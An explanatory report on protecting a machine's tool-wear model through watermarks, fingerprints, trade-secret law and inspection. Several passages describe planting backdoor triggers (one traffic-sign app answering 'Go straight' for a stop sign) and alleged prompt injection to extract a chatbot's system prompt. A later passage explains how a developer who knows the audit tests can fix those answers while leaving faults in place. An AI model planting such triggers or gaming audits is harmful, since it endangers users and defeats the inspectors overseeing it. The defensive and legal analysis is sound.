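For example, a layer with the weights 0.4, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 and the signs −, +, − and + has the sum −0.4 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.3 = −0.4. The sum is negative, so the layer encodes a 0. If the owner wants a 1, training has to shift each weight by about 0.11, to 0.29, −0.09, −0.01 and 0.41, which raises the sum to 0.04. Shifts this large would ruin a layer this small, but larger layers need smaller shifts. In the tool-wear model, shifting each of the 1,280 weights leading into the hidden layer by about 3% of a typical weight is normally enough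 to change one bit.

The owner needs the suspect model's weights to read the mark, and they must be in the expected order. In 2023, Yan and colleagues showed that a thief can destroy this order by adding units that do not affect the output. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, describe three ways to do so:

- Add a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero.
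- Add several identical units whose outgoing weights cancel out.
- Replace a unit with several copies whose outgoing weights add up to the original's, for example 1 and 2 instead of 3.

Jiang and colleagues also developed a tool, CANON, that reverses these changes. It runs test inputs through the altered network, finds units whose outputs are always zero or always proportional to one another, merges them, and adjusts the layers that follow. In their tests, CANON made the mark readable again every time, without access to the original model. If a thief also fine-tuned the network, the copied units might diverge and become harder to find.

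### Triggers with agreed answers

An owner can read some marks by querying the suspect model. In schemes published in 2018 by Adi and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, the owner chooses unusual inputs, called triggers, and assigns each a wrong answer. The owner keeps these pairs secret and trains the model on them along with the normal data. If a suspect model gives many of the assigned answers, it probably derives from the owner's model. In *SEW*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this a benign use of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that attackers plant in other people's models.

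Extraction often loses such a mark. A workshop that trains a surrogate on its log of 100,000 cuts, for example, has no triggers in the log. Researchers have tried two ways around this, both of which Liu and colleagues describe:

- Entangled watermarks (EWE) add a small pattern to normal inputs. During training, an extra term in the loss pushes the network to represent marked and normal inputs in a similar way. A surrogate that learns the normal task should then pick up the mark as well, and removing it should reduce accuracy.
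- DAWN leaves the model unchanged but returns wrong answers to a small fraction of customers' queries. If an extractor trains on these answers, they become the triggers. On a milling machine, they would be wrong feed settings.

### Fingerprints near the decision boundary

Two models trained separately for the same task give the same answers in clear cases, but the boundary between two answers falls in a slightly different place in each. A method called IPGuard starts from an ordinary input and changes it step by step until the owner's model scores two answers almost equally. For the tool-wear model, the result might be a cut that scores 50.5% for full feed and 49.5% for reduced feed.

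An unrelated model would choose full feed for about half of such inputs. It would match the owner's model on 25 out of 50 on average, and on 40 or more with a probability of one in 84,000. An exact copy matches on all 50, but fine-tuning moves the copy's decision boundary, so it no longer matches on some of them. Lukas and colleagues therefore train several surrogates of the owner's model and several unrelated models. They then search for inputs to which the surrogates give the same wrong answer as the owner's model but the unrelated models do not.

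Another method, dataset inference, tests whether a suspect model learned from the builder's training data. Training examples tend to lie further from a model's decision boundary than other inputs do. If the builder's unpublished recordings show this pattern in the suspect model, it probably learned from them, either directly or through the builder's model. The test cannot distinguish a stolen model from a new one trained on stolen recordings.

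### How many matches are enough

Suppose a model sorts pictures into ten classes and has 50 triggers, and a suspect model gives the agreed answer to 20 of them. If an unrelated model matches each trigger with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least *m* matches out of *n* is

$$P(X \ge m) = \sum_{k=m}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

With ten classes, *p* = 0.1 seems reasonable. An unrelated model would then match five triggers on average and have a one in 42 million chance of matching 20 or more.

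However, trained models don't choose classes at random. They learn from similar data and make similar mistakes. Liu and colleagues measured how often unrelated models gave the agreed answers on two sets of photographs with ten classes each. For one scheme, the highest rate was only 1%, probably because the unrelated models gave the correct answer instead. But it reached 28% for a fingerprint and 30% for a watermark. At 28%, an unrelated model has a 1 in 22 chance of matching 20 or more triggers.

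The formula also fails if the triggers resemble one another. If 50 triggers form ten groups of five near-identical inputs, a model that matches one in a group will probably match all five. The owner then has only ten independent tests, and a model that matches four groups by chance produces 20 matches.

| Assumption about an unrelated model | Chance of at least 20 matches out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Matches each trigger with probability 0.1 | 1 in 42 million |
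| Probability 0.1, but triggers match in groups of five | 1 in 78 |
| Probability 0.28 | 1 in 22 |
| Probability ⅓, as with three feed settings | 1 in 5 |

The builder can measure the rate by training several models from scratch on separate parts of its recordings and testing them on the triggers. These models will still resemble each other more than a rival's model would resemble them, since the same technicians recorded all the data on the same machines.

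### Removing a mark

A thief who has the model file can try to remove a mark by fine-tuning the model or by pruning it, which means deleting weights or units that contribute little. In unlearning, a more targeted attack, the thief searches for an input pattern that produces the odd answer, then trains the model to ignore that pattern. Qiu and colleagues consider these attacks much less demanding than extraction, because the thief needs little data and does not have to train a new model.

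Unlearning works because a marked model responds to many patterns that only resemble the real trigger. Qiu and colleagues' method, SEW, trains the model to give the correct answer to slightly altered triggers, so that only the exact trigger produces the marked response. They report that SEW withstood six removal attacks, but they also cite studies that found no scheme that stops every attack.

They did not test SEW against extraction because they expect that anyone with enough data for extraction would train their own model instead. A workshop without wear measurements cannot train its own model.

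*CREDIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested four older methods on surrogates of image classifiers. It scored them by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen surrogate looks more like the original than a randomly chosen unrelated model does, so 50% is no better than guessing. Across four network designs, the methods scored between 41% and 80%.

Those results may be too pessimistic. Shen and colleagues had to rewrite the four methods themselves, and their version of IPGuard reduced one network's accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, although a fingerprint should not change the model. *THEMIS* reports that its own trigger marks remained usable after three extraction attacks.

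### CREDIT and its certificate

Shen and colleagues' own method compares the models' internal descriptions of the same inputs (their embeddings). The owner adds random noise of size σ to the protected model's embedding of each input. An extractor who trains on the resulting answers should end up with a similar embedding. The test measures this similarity as mutual information, which is zero when one embedding reveals nothing about the other. The noise limits it to at most

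$$\beta = \frac{n\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where *n* is the number of inputs and Δ the largest distance between the original embeddings of two neighbouring inputs. The owner accuses a model if its score exceeds the threshold

$$\tau = \beta\left[1 - \rho\, e^{-Q\beta/(\eta d n)}\right]$$

Here *Q* is the number of queries the extractor is assumed to have made, *d* is the length of the embedding, and ρ and η are constants between 0 and 1.

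CREDIT separated surrogates from unrelated models perfectly for all four network designs and reduced accuracy by 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points on two sets of photographs. In additional tests, a surrogate scored 2.29 and unrelated models scored about 0.05. When the extractor accepted some loss of accuracy to disguise the surrogate, the surrogate still scored 2.20.

The certificate is a proof that both kinds of error become rare as the number of test inputs grows. If unrelated models score close to zero, the chance of accusing one is at most

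$$\exp\left(-\frac{2n\tau^2}{C^2}\right), \qquad C = 2(2k+1)\ln n$$

where *k* is a setting of the estimator. With 1,000 test inputs, as in the paper, and *k* = 3, the smallest value tested, *C* is about 97. The threshold has to be below 2.29 to catch the surrogate, so the guaranteed limit on false accusations is no better than 33%. Getting both error rates below 1% would take about 38,000 test inputs. The method may well be more accurate than this, but the proof does not show it.

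The assumption about unrelated models is a bigger problem. Two classifiers that are each right on 95% of pictures from ten equally common classes must agree so often that the mutual information between their answers is about 1.7 or more, far above 0.05. Either the tests did not include a competent rival model for the same task, or the estimates are much too low. Shen and colleagues define independent models as those trained on unrelated data, but a rival's tool-wear model would be trained on related data.

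### Giving each customer a different model

Leroux, Vanassche and Simoens, in *Multi-bit, Black-box Watermarking of Deep Neural Networks in Embedded Applications*, developed a way to trace a leak to one customer. The researchers, from Ghent University and the research centre imec, mark a finished model in three steps:

1. They divide the classes into two groups, one for 0 and one for 1. In one test, animals stood for 0 and vehicles for 1.
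2. They blend a picture from each group and adjust the result until the model is undecided between the two classes. They repeat this to get 30 triggers.
3. For each customer, they fine-tune a copy of the model so that its answers to the 30 triggers spell out that customer's code.

All customers share the same triggers, so the owner needs only 30 queries to read the code from a suspect model. In principle, 30 bits allow about a billion versions. Making a version took between 2 and 47 seconds. Accuracy did not fall on handwritten digits, but fell from 93.2% to 91.8% on small photographs and from 79.5% to 77.5% on ImageNet, a large photo collection.

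Fine-tuning changed at most three of the 30 bits. Resetting the last layer and retraining changed up to ten on ImageNet. Adding noise to the inputs made the ImageNet mark unreadable, but also made the model much less accurate.

With random codes and 2,000 machines, three wrong bits are harmless because the chance that any other customer's code fits equally well is under 1%. With six wrong bits, one or two other customers' codes would fit equally well, and with ten, about 99 would. Leroux and colleagues suggest adding redundancy to the codes, which would require more triggers. They did not test what happens if a thief buys two machines and averages the weights of their models. This could make the bits on which the two codes differ, about half of them, hard to read.

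### Marking models already in use

Many models go on sale without a mark. *THEMIS* presents a tool that would let an app store mark models in phone apps without the developer's training data. The tool rebuilds the read-only model file so that it can change the weights, then calculates new ones for the last layer. If *H* contains the inputs to that layer for all the triggers, and *b* its offsets, the layer's scores are *HW* + *b*. The tool swaps the scores of the correct and the agreed label, which gives new target scores *S*, and calculates

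$$W' = H^{+}(S - b)$$

where $H^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the best available solution when no exact one exists. This takes a single calculation instead of further training.

The tool marked 327 of 403 apps (81%). In tests on 12 models, marking reduced accuracy by less than 0.9 percentage points when data was plentiful, but by 3.5 to 12.8 points when only synthetic data was available. The researchers treat a model as marked if it gives the agreed answer to at least 40% of the triggers, a threshold they based on 100 marked and 100 unmarked models.

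A machine builder could use such a tool to mark a model it bought from a supplier in read-only form. It can retrain its own models to add a mark and send them out as an update. Neither approach marks copies that a thief already has. The tool could also help an attacker plant a backdoor or add a second mark, so the researchers want to restrict it to authorised app stores.

### False accusations

An owner can also cheat by claiming an unrelated model as a copy of its own, as Liu and colleagues showed. The owner slightly alters ordinary pictures so that its own model and several others trained for the same task misclassify them. Other models, including ones trained later, will often misclassify them too. The owner registers the pictures as triggers and waits for a competitor to release a product.

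The table shows the percentage of triggers matched, for photographs in ten classes. The innocent model differed from the accuser's in both structure and training data.

| Scheme | Unrelated models, at most | Fine-tuned copies, at least | Innocent model, dishonest triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd labels for unrelated pictures (Adi) | 10 | 48 | 94 |
| Entangled pattern (EWE) | 2 | 64 | 69 |
| Triggers that look like normal pictures (Li) | 23 | 100 | 94 |
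| Wrong answers to some queries (DAWN) | 1 | 76 | 69 |
| Fingerprint made to survive extraction (Lukas) | 28 | 87 | 94 |

If a judge sets the threshold halfway between the first two columns of figures, all five schemes identify the innocent model as a copy. If the judge requires as many matches as the least similar fine-tuned copy produces, only Li's scheme and DAWN avoid this error. The attack also worked against Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, which matched 68% of the triggers. Preparing the triggers took less than 20 minutes, not counting the time to train the other models.

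One common safeguard is for the owner to register the mark beforehand by depositing a hash of the model and its triggers with a third party that records the date. The hash reveals nothing useful about the model, but the owner can use it later to prove that the triggers have not changed. This stops an accuser from inventing triggers after studying a competitor's model, but not the attack by Liu and colleagues, in which the accuser prepares the triggers in advance.

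A stronger safeguard is to let the third party choose the triggers. For a watermark, the owner then has to contact the third party before releasing each model, whereas a fingerprint lets the owner wait until there is a dispute. *FIT-Print* (2025) instead requires the fingerprint to match a fixed target, which leaves a dishonest owner less freedom to make a false claim.

A judge can also train several unrelated models and reject the claim if those models match the triggers too. This is practical for photographs, which are easy to obtain. For tool wear, the judge would need recordings with measured wear, which perhaps only the two parties to the dispute have.

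### Testing a rival's closed machine

Leroux and colleagues point out that a watermark or fingerprint does not help when the thief uses the model internally. If a workshop installs a stolen tool-wear model on six of its own machines, the builder cannot test the copies.

If a rival sells machines with the stolen model, the builder can buy one, unplug the sensors and feed in the triggers, as an extractor would. If each trigger is a two-second signal, 50 of them take less than two minutes. But the rival's machine may have different sensors, and its control program can alter or reject the builder's signals, just as it can with an extractor's. A small change to a signal is enough to move a boundary fingerprint to the wrong side of the decision boundary.

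The machine also shows only which of three settings it has chosen. If an unrelated model matches a third of the triggers, 36 of 50 must match to give the same certainty as 20 of 50 would with ten classes. Using more triggers can make up for errors along the way. With 500 triggers, a match rate of 50% would be about eight standard deviations above one third. The builder can check that one third is the right comparison by running the same test on machines from other manufacturers it does not suspect of copying.

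CREDIT and marks in the weights help here only if the builder gets the model out of the rival's machine, and the rival may have encrypted it. Whether a court would order the rival to hand over the model depends on the rules of evidence.

### Odd answers in a safety-approved machine

A trigger is a deliberate fault. In *THEMIS*, the researchers' trigger made a traffic-sign app with more than 500,000 downloads answer "Go straight" for a stop sign. A trigger that made the tool-wear model choose full feed for a broken tool would be just as dangerous.

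The builder could allow only cautious wrong answers, such as reducing the feed when full feed would be correct. An accidental trigger would then waste time instead of breaking a tool. But marked models also respond to inputs that resemble the triggers, so the builder can't give a safety assessor a complete list of the inputs that cause odd behaviour. SEW narrows the range of these similar inputs but doesn't eliminate it.

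Separate versions for each customer are even harder to approve. Each of the 2,000 versions has slightly different weights and makes slightly different mistakes, so an assessor's tests of one do not cover the others.

For the tool-wear model, the builder can avoid these problems by using a fingerprint, which leaves the model unchanged, and hiding a serial number in the last bit of each of 11 weights. If the weights are 32-bit, this changes each one by at most about one part in eight million, and the builder can calculate the largest possible effect on the scores. A thief who knows about the serial number can erase it by overwriting those bits, but it would identify the source of a file copied without changes.

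## The model as a trade secret

If a serial number in a rival's machine matches one customer's controller, the builder knows where the copied file came from. To stop the rival's sales, the builder must also persuade a court that the model was a protected secret and that someone took or used it unlawfully. Trade-secret law covers models better than copyright or patent law does, but it gives buyers considerable freedom to study what they have bought.

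### The three-part test

Article 2 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) defines a trade secret for the member states, whose national laws put the directive into effect. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners sue in federal court and uses the definition in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021). Both definitions have three elements:

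- The information is secret. In the EU, this means that people who normally deal with such information neither know it generally nor have ready access to it. The American test asks whether others could readily find it out "through proper means".
- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- Its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The weights of the tool-wear model probably meet all three conditions. Nobody outside the company knows the 1,539 numbers, and a rival who had them would save two years of measuring. Simpler models might not qualify, because the information must not be "readily" available. A buyer can work out the weights of a linear model with 20 inputs from 21 exact answers, so a court could find that they stopped being secret when the first machine went on sale. Neither law sets a number of queries or hours above which information is no longer readily available.

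The model's structure is a weaker candidate for trade secret protection. Anyone can see where the builder mounted the sensors, and a published design such as ResNet-18 is not secret. However, the EU definition also covers information that is secret in its "precise configuration and assembly", so an unusual combination of familiar layers, sensors and scaling steps can qualify. A builder that fine-tuned a public model can claim only what it added.

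| | Secret? | Valuable because secret? | Typical reasonable steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, unless a few queries reveal them | Yes, they save a rival the measurements | Encryption on the machine, limits in the contract |
| Structure | Only the unusual choices | Somewhat, it saves trial and error | Encryption, no publication of details |
| Training data | Yes, if they stay with the builder | Yes, a rival could train and improve its own model | Restricted access, confidentiality agreements |
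| Control algorithm | The source code is, the machine's visible behaviour is not | Yes | Encrypted program, access rights for engineers |

### Why a breakable lock still counts

The steps taken to protect a trade secret have to be reasonable, which is a much lower standard than unbreakable. In *du Pont v. Christopher* (1970), the best-known American decision on this point, two photographers flew over a half-built chemical plant in Texas and took pictures that could reveal a secret process. The appeals court held that du Pont did not have to put a roof over the construction site to keep its trade secret protection.

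By the same reasoning, a builder that encrypts its models, gives each machine its own key and limits which employees can open the original files should keep its trade secret even though a laboratory can read weights with an oscilloscope. The developers who left models unencrypted in 41% of the phone apps described earlier would struggle to show that they had protected them, unless they had taken other steps. What is reasonable can also change. If the manufacturer announces that attackers can extract a shared key, a builder that keeps relying on it for years would have a weaker case than one that replaces it.

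However, encrypting the data in a product does not make it a breach of confidence to decrypt that data. In *Mars v Teknowledge* (1999), an English court considered a machine that recognises coins from sensor readings. Mars had encrypted the stored numbers used to tell one coin from another, and Teknowledge bought a machine, broke the encryption and worked out how to recalibrate it for new coins. The judge found no breach of confidence, since anyone could buy the machine and a buyer was entitled to find out how it worked. Teknowledge did admit infringing copyright and database rights. The decision predates the EU directive, but its facts closely resemble those of a customer decrypting a tool-wear model.

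Encryption therefore helps the builder prove that it had a secret and makes the secret harder to reach. Rules against bypassing technical locks may also apply, though they generally protect copyrighted works. OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, included a claim under the American version of these rules in a lawsuit over its chatbot. A builder could use the rules to protect its control program, but for a file containing only weights, it would first have to show that copyright covers the weights.

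### The right to take a machine apart

Under Article 3 of the European Union's trade secrets directive, one lawful way to acquire a trade secret is through "observation, study, disassembly or testing" of a product. The product must be available to the public or lawfully held by someone with no valid legal duty to limit what they learn from it. The U.S. Code excludes reverse engineering from "improper means", its term for wrongful ways of obtaining a secret. Halligan (2024) notes that Congress added this exclusion to a definition it otherwise took from a model law for the states. According to the ABA's *Reverse Engineering* (2017), all state trade-secret laws also permit reverse engineering.

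This settles what happens if the contract has no clause on recording the machine's outputs, a question the earlier definition of theft left open. A workshop that has bought the milling machine may open it, measure its power use, feed signals into its sockets and log every output. If it obtains the weights this way and owes the builder no duty of confidentiality, trade-secret law does not stop it from using them in other machines. The workshop could even publish the weights, and the builder could then no longer enforce trade-secret rights in them against anyone.

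A rival may also develop the same model independently. Both laws expressly allow this, however closely the two models agree.

These freedoms protect only people who used them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 1136 Defenses* explains that a defendant cannot escape liability by arguing that reverse engineering could have revealed the secret. Liability depends on how the defendant got it. A rival that bribed a service technician for the model file is liable even if a weekend of queries would have produced an equally good copy. An honest rival should therefore keep its purchase receipt and laboratory records.

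### How far a contract can forbid it

A builder can try to close this gap by making customers agree not to study the model. According to Recital 16, in the directive's explanatory introduction, a contract can forbid reverse engineering, but the law can limit such agreements. The EU Data Act, among other laws, limits what a builder may forbid.

The wording of Article 3 is ambiguous because it mentions the duty to limit acquisition only after the words about a product in someone's lawful possession. On one reading, the duty has no effect on a product that the builder also sells to the public. On another, which fits the recital better, a valid ban binds the customer who signed it even if the product is also sold to the public. A builder that sells to selected customers under individual contracts is therefore safer than one that sells through a catalogue.

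American courts also differ on whether a contract can make reverse engineering improper. Fish & Richardson's *IP Law Essentials* describes a Texas case in which a company had agreed to keep a technology confidential but gave a device to a third party to reverse-engineer. The court let the trade-secret claim proceed, reasoning that reverse engineering is a proper means only if nothing, including a contract, prohibits it. In a similar case, a California court held that private parties cannot widen the state's definition of improper means by agreement. Under that ruling, breaking the agreement may still be a breach of contract, but it does not make the reverse engineering misappropriation, the legal term for wrongfully taking or using a trade secret.

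The difference between a contract claim and a trade secret claim matters most when the model reaches a third party. Suppose a workshop breaks its contract with the builder, extracts the tool-wear model and sells it to a manufacturer. The manufacturer never signed anything, so under contract law the builder could recover money from the workshop but could not stop the manufacturer. Under Article 4 of the directive, the workshop acts unlawfully by breaking its contractual duty to limit use of the secret, and so does the manufacturer if it uses the model when it knew or should have known of the breach. Importing or selling goods that benefit significantly from the secret is unlawful under the same condition.

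The form of the deal also determines how much a customer can study.

| | Machine sold | Machine leased | Model offered as a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer holds | The machine and the model in it | The same, but the builder still owns the machine | Only the answers |
| Studying it if the contract is silent | Lawful | Probably lawful, since the customer holds it lawfully | Recording answers is hard to challenge, breaking into the server is unlawful |
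| Studying it against a ban | Depends on the country or state | Easier for the builder to challenge, because a lease normally limits use | A breach of terms, and the builder can end access |
| Who escapes the ban | Someone who buys the machine second-hand in good faith | Few people, as long as the builder gets every machine back | Someone who finds published answers without opening an account |

A customer who leases a machine for ten years has plenty of time to copy its model, and the builder still has to detect the copying, so leasing protects the model less than it seems to. A ban on reverse engineering also doesn't cover the easiest way to copy the model, which is to log the machine's settings during normal production. The contract should therefore state that the customer may use the logged settings to run and maintain the machine, but not to train a replacement for the model.

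### Copyright and patents

Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that lawyers say companies are turning to trade-secret suits partly because AI technologies have relatively little other protection. Copyright does cover the control program, which engineers wrote. A rival that lawfully studies the program may learn how it limits the feed rate but may not copy the code into its own product.

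It is uncertain whether copyright covers the weights. Copyright protects original expression by a human author, but training produced the 1,539 weights without an engineer choosing any of them, and they are purely functional. A builder could argue that its engineers chose the structure, selected the examples and decided when to stop training, and that the weights are part of a computer program, like compiled code, which nobody types by hand either. This argument is stronger for the selection of training examples than for the weights, because hardly any of the engineers' choices can be seen in an individual weight.

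Copyright is even less likely to protect the answers. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, notes that most copyright offices refuse to treat AI outputs as human works, and that an American court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work needs a human author. Karim concludes that, on traditional principles, training another model on such outputs does not infringe copyright. This would be true of the milling machine's answers even if a person had written them, because an instruction to a motor such as "reduce the feed" contains no creative expression.

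Unlike a trade secret, a patent can be enforced against a rival who reverse-engineered the machine or had the same idea independently. It lasts up to 20 years from filing. In return, the owner must explain the invention well enough for other specialists to carry it out, and patent offices normally publish the application after 18 months. A patent on a method of setting the feed rate from vibration and motor current would reveal which signals to use and how to process them. The builder would not normally have to disclose the weights, so it could patent the method and keep the weights and recordings secret.

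Not every method that uses machine learning can be patented. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), an American appeals court rejected patents that applied ordinary machine learning to scheduling television programmes without improving the machine learning itself. A method that physically controls a cutting tool has a better chance, though a patent on adding a standard network to a known machine might still be rejected as obvious. If the patent failed, the builder would have disclosed its method to competitors without gaining any patent protection.

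### Is distillation misappropriation?

Both sides in the dispute over the distillation of Claude have arguments that carry over to a machine.

Some argue that distillation is not theft because no file is taken. Karim compares it to a student attending a professor's public lectures and building a shorter course from the notes. The operator gives every answer to a customer voluntarily, so no single answer is secret, and copyright does not protect the way a system works. Another argument is that distillation is common, which Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, repeated to Chen and Zhang (2026) in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. This has little bearing on the legal question, since common practices such as photocopying can still infringe someone's rights.

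The argument for treating model extraction as misappropriation is that many answers together can reveal something that no single answer does. An American appeals court accepted a version of this argument in *Compulife v. Newman*. Compulife let the public look up life-insurance prices one at a time, and the defendants used a program to collect more than 43 million quotes. The court ruled in 2020 that taking so much of the database could be misappropriation even though each quote was public, and in 2024 it upheld a judgment for Compulife. An extractor, however, infers a function from examples instead of copying database entries, and that inference looks more like reverse engineering.

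How the extractor got access may therefore matter more than the training. The American definition of improper means includes misrepresentation, so if a company opens thousands of accounts under false names, the operator can argue that the access itself was improper. Breach of contract is simpler to argue if the terms forbid training a competing model, but the operator must then show that the defendant accepted those terms and how much the breach cost.

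A workshop that logs data from its own milling machine has deceived nobody and has no account to misuse, so it has most likely done nothing unlawful unless its contract restricts logging. If the contract does, the workshop has breached it. Whether it has also misappropriated a trade secret depends on the same question on which Texas and California disagree.

### Three suits over queries

OpenEvidence brought three lawsuits in 2025 that might have clarified the legal position. It accused competitors of using prompt injection, inputs written to make a chatbot reveal its internal instructions. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the alleged secret in the suit against Pathway Medical was the system prompt, the standing instructions that steer the model. None of the suits involved copied weights.

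Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025) reports OpenEvidence's allegation that Pathway impersonated a medical provider in Florida to gain access. Pathway (2025) replied that OpenEvidence had not identified a trade secret or described any misappropriation, and that the federal law against computer fraud does not apply to public websites.

| Defendant | Filed | Outcome |
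|---|---|---|
| Pathway Medical | February 2025 | OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October 2025, after Doximity had bought Pathway |
| Veracity Health | June 2025 | Settlement announced in October 2025 |
| Doximity | June 2025 | Settled in October 2026 |

OpenEvidence's suit against Doximity went furthest. 何 (2026) reports in *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解* that OpenEvidence dropped its trade-secret claim and relied instead on computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment. Doximity denied the accusations and countersued for defamation and false advertising. In January 2026 the judge allowed both sides' claims to continue. The companies settled while exchanging evidence, when OpenEvidence faced a deadline to hand over internal messages, and asked the court to dismiss all claims permanently. No judge decided whether questioning a model can amount to stealing a trade secret,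 but OpenEvidence's choice to drop that claim is telling because it had the most to gain from such a ruling.

A Chinese case comes closer to an industrial model. The operator of the video app Douyin had trained a model that turned users' faces into comic drawings, and a competing camera app released a similar effect. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a ruling against the competitor, finding that its model closely matched Douyin's in structure and parameters. The court relied on a general rule against unfair competition, so Douyin did not have to prove that it held a trade secret. Recital 17 of the EU directive mentions such national laws as a possible answer to "parasitic copying" of products that are easy to reverse-engineer. The directive does not harmonise these laws, so a German or French builder would have to check its own country's law.

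### Stolen by insiders

Courts have much less difficulty when an employee takes the files. The clearest industrial precedent concerns AMSC, an American company that supplied control software and electronics for wind turbines. Its largest customer, the Chinese manufacturer Sinovel, had contracts with AMSC worth about $800 million. In 2011 Sinovel recruited an engineer at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary, who downloaded the source code from a server in Wisconsin. Sinovel used an adapted version to run turbines without paying AMSC.

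An Austrian court sent the engineer to prison that year. A federal jury in Wisconsin convicted Sinovel in January 2018, and in July the court imposed the maximum fine of $1.5 million. Sinovel also agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million to settle the dispute. The judge had put AMSC's losses at more than $550 million, so AMSC recovered about a tenth of them after seven years. Sinovel already had turbines running the compiled software and could have tried to reverse-engineer it, but the company went to an insider for the source code.

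Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about the chips and software Google uses to train large models between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). A jury convicted Ding on 14 counts in January 2026, but Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge threw out the seven counts of economic espionage because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. The seven counts of trade-secret theft, each with a maximum of ten years in prison, still stand, and Ding is appealing. In October the US government imposed sanctions on Ding's company and four investment entities. China Money Network's article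 on the sanctions incorrectly describes Ding as still convicted of espionage.

Suing the company that hires the insider is harder. xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining its secrets through former employees, and Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 and again in June. The June order does not let xAI amend its complaint again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports her reasoning that asking new employees about their past work does not amount to encouraging them to steal. A machine builder whose engineer moves to a competitor would need evidence that the competitor asked for, received or used the files.

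### Proving it without giving it away

Even if xAI had got past this stage, it would have had to show that OpenAI's products used what the employees took. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* calls this one of the hardest questions in such cases. A builder with a small model has an advantage over xAI here, because a serial number in the last bits of 11 weights, or a file that matches byte for byte, connects the rival's machine to the builder's far more directly than a similarity between two chatbots does.

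The builder may have to disclose part of the secret to win the case. Under Article 9 of the European Union's directive, a court can restrict access to documents and hearings, but it must admit at least one person from each party, along with the lawyers. Everyone involved must keep the information confidential after the case ends, but the rival's representative will still know what made the tool-wear model work, such as which sensor mattered most.

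If the builder wins in the EU, the court can ban the rival's machines from the market and order the rival to destroy or hand over the files. The court can have suspect machines seized before judgment, but the builder may have to provide security and compensate the rival if the claim fails. National law sets a deadline for suing of at most six years. Larger American awards can take years to become final. Law360's *The Biggest Trade Secret Rulings Of 2026* (2026) reports that one appeals court overturned the insulin-pump maker Insulet's victory and, within days, gave a software company a new chance to win larger damages from Ford.

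## Secrecy and inspection

A builder that never sues anyone does not have to show its model to a court, but it may still have to show it to an inspector. A milling machine can injure people nearby, so someone other than the builder has to assess the software that controls it. A model is auditable for a particular inspector if they can verify everything the inspection requires without relying on the builder's word.

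Inspectors can have four kinds of access. Documents describe how the builder designed and tested the model. Black-box access lets the inspector choose inputs and record the outputs. White-box access adds the weights and every intermediate number the model computes. Training data, here the recorded cuts, show which conditions the model was and was not trained on.

| Inspector | What the inspector must establish | Access this usually takes |
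|---|---|---|
| Customer | The machine performs as promised on the customer's own parts | Queries in normal use |
| Certification body | Every machine of this type is safe, even in rare conditions | Documents, a sample machine, sometimes the weights and data |
| Market authority | Machines on sale match the approved type and comply with the law | Documents, a machine bought on the market, a way to identify the installed model |
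| Accident investigator | What this machine computed before the accident, and why | Logs, the exact model it was running, and the training data if the fault may lie there |

A customer can therefore audit a completely secret model, at least for the customer's own purposes. An accident investigator needs the most access, including the exact version of the model that was running, because a slightly newer version may produce different settings when the last minute before the accident is replayed.

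### How secrecy could defeat inspection

The argument that nobody can properly inspect a secret model has five premises:

1. Some inspectors must establish that the model is safe even in conditions nobody has tried.
2. Documents and queries cannot establish this.
3. Any stronger test requires the builder to hand over the weights or the training data.
4. Anyone who receives these can leak them, and a leak ends the secret.
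5. The builder will therefore refuse, and the law does not overcome the refusal.

The first premise is true of the certification body but not of the customer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons for the second. A system accepts too many inputs to test them all, so auditors must guess which ones matter and tend to miss rare failures and backdoors. They also cannot study the model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the tests can correct the answers to those tests and leave the underlying fault in place.

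All of this applies to the tool-wear model. Twenty readings at only ten levels each give $10^{20}$ combinations, and testing them all at ten a second would take about 300 billion years. The control program overrides the model in some situations, so testing the machine does not show what the model alone would do. If the machine defends against extraction by stopping when its readings are physically impossible, it will also stop on an inspector's test bench.

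*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, which lets them query a model, because it provides evidence about the actual system, works for any type of model, and carries fewer risks than stronger access. It leaves open when stronger access is necessary, so it is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that queries alone are not enough.

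Whether tests are enough depends on how rare a failure the inspector must rule out. If *n* independent tests under realistic conditions produce no failure, the inspector can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The milling machine makes 72 million decisions a year. To show that fewer than one of these is dangerous, the inspector needs 216 million tests without a failure, which would take 250 days on the machine itself. A copy of the model on an ordinary computer could run them in minutes, but the inspector would still need 216 million realistic inputs, and the result would not cover conditions missing from them.

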